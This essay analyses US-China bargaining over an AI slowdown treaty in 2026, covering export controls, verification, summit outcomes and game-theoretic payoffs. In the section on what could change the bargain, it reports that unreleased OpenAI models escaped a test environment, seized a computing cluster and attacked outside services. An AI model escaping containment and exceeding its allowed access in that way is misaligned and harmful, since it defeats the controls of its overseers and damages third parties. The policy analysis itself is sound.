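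Many Chinese commentators suspect that the United States talks about AI safety to keep its lead. Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries compete over how to define AI risk. In her account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley companies indispensable partners in controlling the danger. She considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary and would let different systems of rules compete. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, the former Chinese diplomat Fu complains that American efforts to block China's technological progress have damaged the atmosphere for cooperation.

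These suspicions have some basis, since Amodei's plan for a slowdown includes tighter chip controls on China. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said Xi would follow his own agenda and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

China has nevertheless supported international rules for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2023 statement in which the foreign ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI wants a treaty and chose its examples to show that one is possible. A government can support such an institution without accepting any limit on its own compute.

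### Does the weaker side want a treaty?

In *AI 2027*, China seeks a treaty because it has less compute. Dodge and Hochberg also say that China wants arms control partly because it is behind (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank). But in September 2026, American chief executives called for a coordinated slowdown, and China's government dismissed the idea.

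For a country that is behind, a freeze prevents a worse defeat if it expects the gap to grow, but takes away its chance to catch up if it expects the gap to close. In *AI 2027* the gap is growing very fast, so it makes sense for China to seek a freeze through diplomacy. In reality, Chinese models have so far stayed close to the frontier, and China is also counting on wide adoption of AI, so it has little reason to accept a freeze now.

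That could change if automated research gave American companies a rapidly growing lead. In the worked example, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, China would accept as little as 14 units once it thought its chance of winning had fallen from 50% to 20%. Washington might have lost interest by then, as it does in *AI 2027*. The scenario is plausible about what China would want in the circumstances it describes, but it is not a good guide to what China wanted in 2026.

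### The American debate

President Trump opposes new limits. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Forlini. After meeting Xi later that month, he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason that September, saying the United States could not pause because China would not. If that is the only obstacle, the two countries are in an assurance game, and reliable evidence that China would stop could change American policy. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States would want to keep going even if China stopped. The administration has not said publicly whether it would stop if China did.

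Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign a treaty and then cheat. They expect that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it, while the Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They point to China's record on trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms-control treaties. They would rather use export controls to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise for as long as possible, and they cite estimates that these controls could remain effective for five to ten years.

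The two legal systems do differ. An American company could challenge its government in court, and an American employee could talk to a newspaper at much less risk than a Chinese one. But the history is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining a 1972 ban that had no inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had inspections, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles. As Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge, the other countries knew about Germany's violations. Those countries failed to act, so a treaty on AI would need a credible response to cheating as well as inspectors.

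Their alternative has a similar weakness. They argue that inspectors cannot meaningfully limit computing time, model weights or talent, but they want export controls on the same things, including chips already sold. Those controls also require the United States to know where the chips are, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of them.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause. They claimed that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that the ability to slow it down is a good response. IFP examined all three claims.

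IFP found some evidence for the first claim. In a simple METR forecast, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But in August, Epoch AI's tests still showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. The risks were harder to measure, but IFP thought they were serious enough to prepare for. It also found "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed a narrower meaning. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move staff and compute into safety work or customer products. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

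IFP calls for spending on preparation now, including a datacentre built so that outsiders can verify all its work and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, which it says would give Washington more time and leverage. As with Amodei's plan, these controls could make China less willing to cooperate.

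Support from AI companies may make a slowdown look more credible to Americans, because the companies would lose some business. Abroad, it seems to have made a slowdown look less credible. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's proposal was "self-serving" and an attempt to hold on to a vanishing lead.

American politics could also block or undo any agreement. Friedman notes that private companies own the laboratories and datacentres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide property disputes. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a ban on all nuclear tests in 1999. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can easily abandon them.

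American public opinion might help. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That does not show they would accept Chinese inspectors or equality with China. IFP worries that public anger could instead lead to badly designed measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI datacentres. If Congress passed such a ban without an agreement with China, the United States would also give up something it could have traded for Chinese restraint.

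### The 2026 talks

Trump and Xi first discussed AI that year at their May summit in Beijing. The White House's summary of the summit covered aircraft, farm products and minerals but not AI. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, CFR reported. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard (2026) noted that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent.

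Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" to describe the wider relationship, but Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, found that Washington emphasised business deals while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. Such ambiguity can help leaders finish a summit on good terms, but it would be dangerous in a treaty on compute because each side could accuse the other of breaking a rule that they had understood differently.

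Expectations were low before the September summit in Washington. A former Trump administration official told Politico, "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

The main written account of what followed is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits and would meet again by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue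 is not specifically about AI that surpasses the best humans.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to report. Mills was more cautious than the White House, describing the outcome as an agreement to discuss a way to report incidents. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

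Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to be "always under human control". Voice of America reported in November that Bessent had described an agreement to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI. That agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

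| Meeting | Announced outcome | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | China's foreign ministry and Bessent |
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep AI models from non-state actors | Bessent |
| Washington, September | An SI Dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House |
| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should always be under human control | China |
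| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent |

None of these outcomes limits compute, training or research, and most avoid the problem of dividing the gains. Both countries lose if terrorists get a powerful model or if one government mistakes an accident for an attack, so neither falls behind by cooperating on these dangers. Friedman favours starting with such measures, then gradually adding limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. The talks have not gone beyond the first step.

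### What could change the bargain

A serious accident could make both governments more afraid of catastrophe, but so far accidents have changed the minds of some companies more than those of either government. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face, according to IFP. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for slower development. The governments responded with the plan for an incident channel, but Trump still rejected new guardrails.

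A much worse accident might have a larger effect. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, although the superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. But Chinese officials may not find the comparison encouraging. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls describing this slow progress to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

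An accident could also intensify the race. If it happened at a Chinese company, American leaders might conclude that their own companies were more careful and had to win. Chinese leaders could draw the same conclusion from an American accident. An accident would encourage restraint only if each government believed that its own project could fail in the same way.

A narrower gap would make equal terms easier for Washington to accept. If the American chance of winning in the worked example fell from 80% to 55%, and both sides recognised this, the United States would settle for about 47 units and China for about 38, given a 5% risk of catastrophe. An equal split would then satisfy both. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks Chinese officials used to consider the risks of advanced models distant but have become more interested in safety as Chinese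 companies have approached the frontier.

The American response to recent Chinese progress has been less conciliatory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a "firestorm" among American policymakers in July, according to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America. Washington tightened its chip rules in November. Chinese leaders might also be less willing to stop when they seem close to winning. Gan's model suggests that even if both governments signed, they would find the agreement harder to keep as near equals.

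Failed sabotage could make a treaty more attractive, because a government that believes it can cripple its rival's project has less reason to negotiate. But in *AI 2027*, Washington responds to the failure of its cyberattacks by asking for plans for military strikes rather than a treaty. After Stuxnet, the United States negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An attack discovered during negotiations could also convince the victim that its rival had never been serious about negotiating.

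Proven inspection tools would address the objection that China would cheat. Suppose a treaty offers the United States 80 units of value, but the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China will cheat successfully and leave it with nothing. The offer is then worth only 56, less than the 71 it expects from racing when the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If better tools cut the chance of successful cheating to 5%, the offer is worth 76 and the United States should sign. But if the treaty offers only 50 units, even perfect inspections would not make it better than racing, so Friedman is right that verification cannot fix unacceptable terms.

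The tools will take time to develop. By Friedman's account, the Plan A team judged that much of the essential work had not started or was behind schedule. The tools could also worsen relations if the United States first used them to enforce export controls. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. China would probably be less suspicious of a tool that the two countries developed together for a treaty than of one it first encountered as an American restriction.

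Washington could offer looser chip controls in return for Chinese limits on training. Friedman supports such relief if it is conditional. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own chips, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage. The number of chips exported would matter too. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, each with about the same processing power as an H100. Delivering them all would roughly double China's compute.

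The H200 episode shows how hard this trade would be. Washington loosened the controls and received little in return, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), and Beijing then held back large imports. The decision alarmed American hawks, one of whom called the exports "possibly decisive in the AI race", the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. If China broke its promises, the United States would struggle to recover chips already delivered. It could more easily cut off access to rented chips, although it restricted that access in November.

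*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to mutual limits. The first point is consistent with what Chinese officials say. The threat is risky because China could retaliate with its own controls on minerals. It would have a better chance of working if the deal also gave China a realistic way to improve its position.

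Other countries have some influence over both sides. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Together they could slow the race by limiting supplies, but Friedman expects each to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees or a share of the profits. Countries without such industries can offer or withhold diplomatic support. Lu thinks Beijing has a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns about AI, particularly in countries where it hopes to sell its technology.

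This competition for support could also divide the world into two camps. Dodge and Hochberg see China's new AI organisation as a way for Beijing to write rules in its own favour, and call global AI governance "an attack vector". If Washington shares this view, it may reject even sensible proposals because they come from Shanghai. Countries that trade with both powers could reduce this risk by proposing limits themselves, so that neither government would have to accept its rival's plan.
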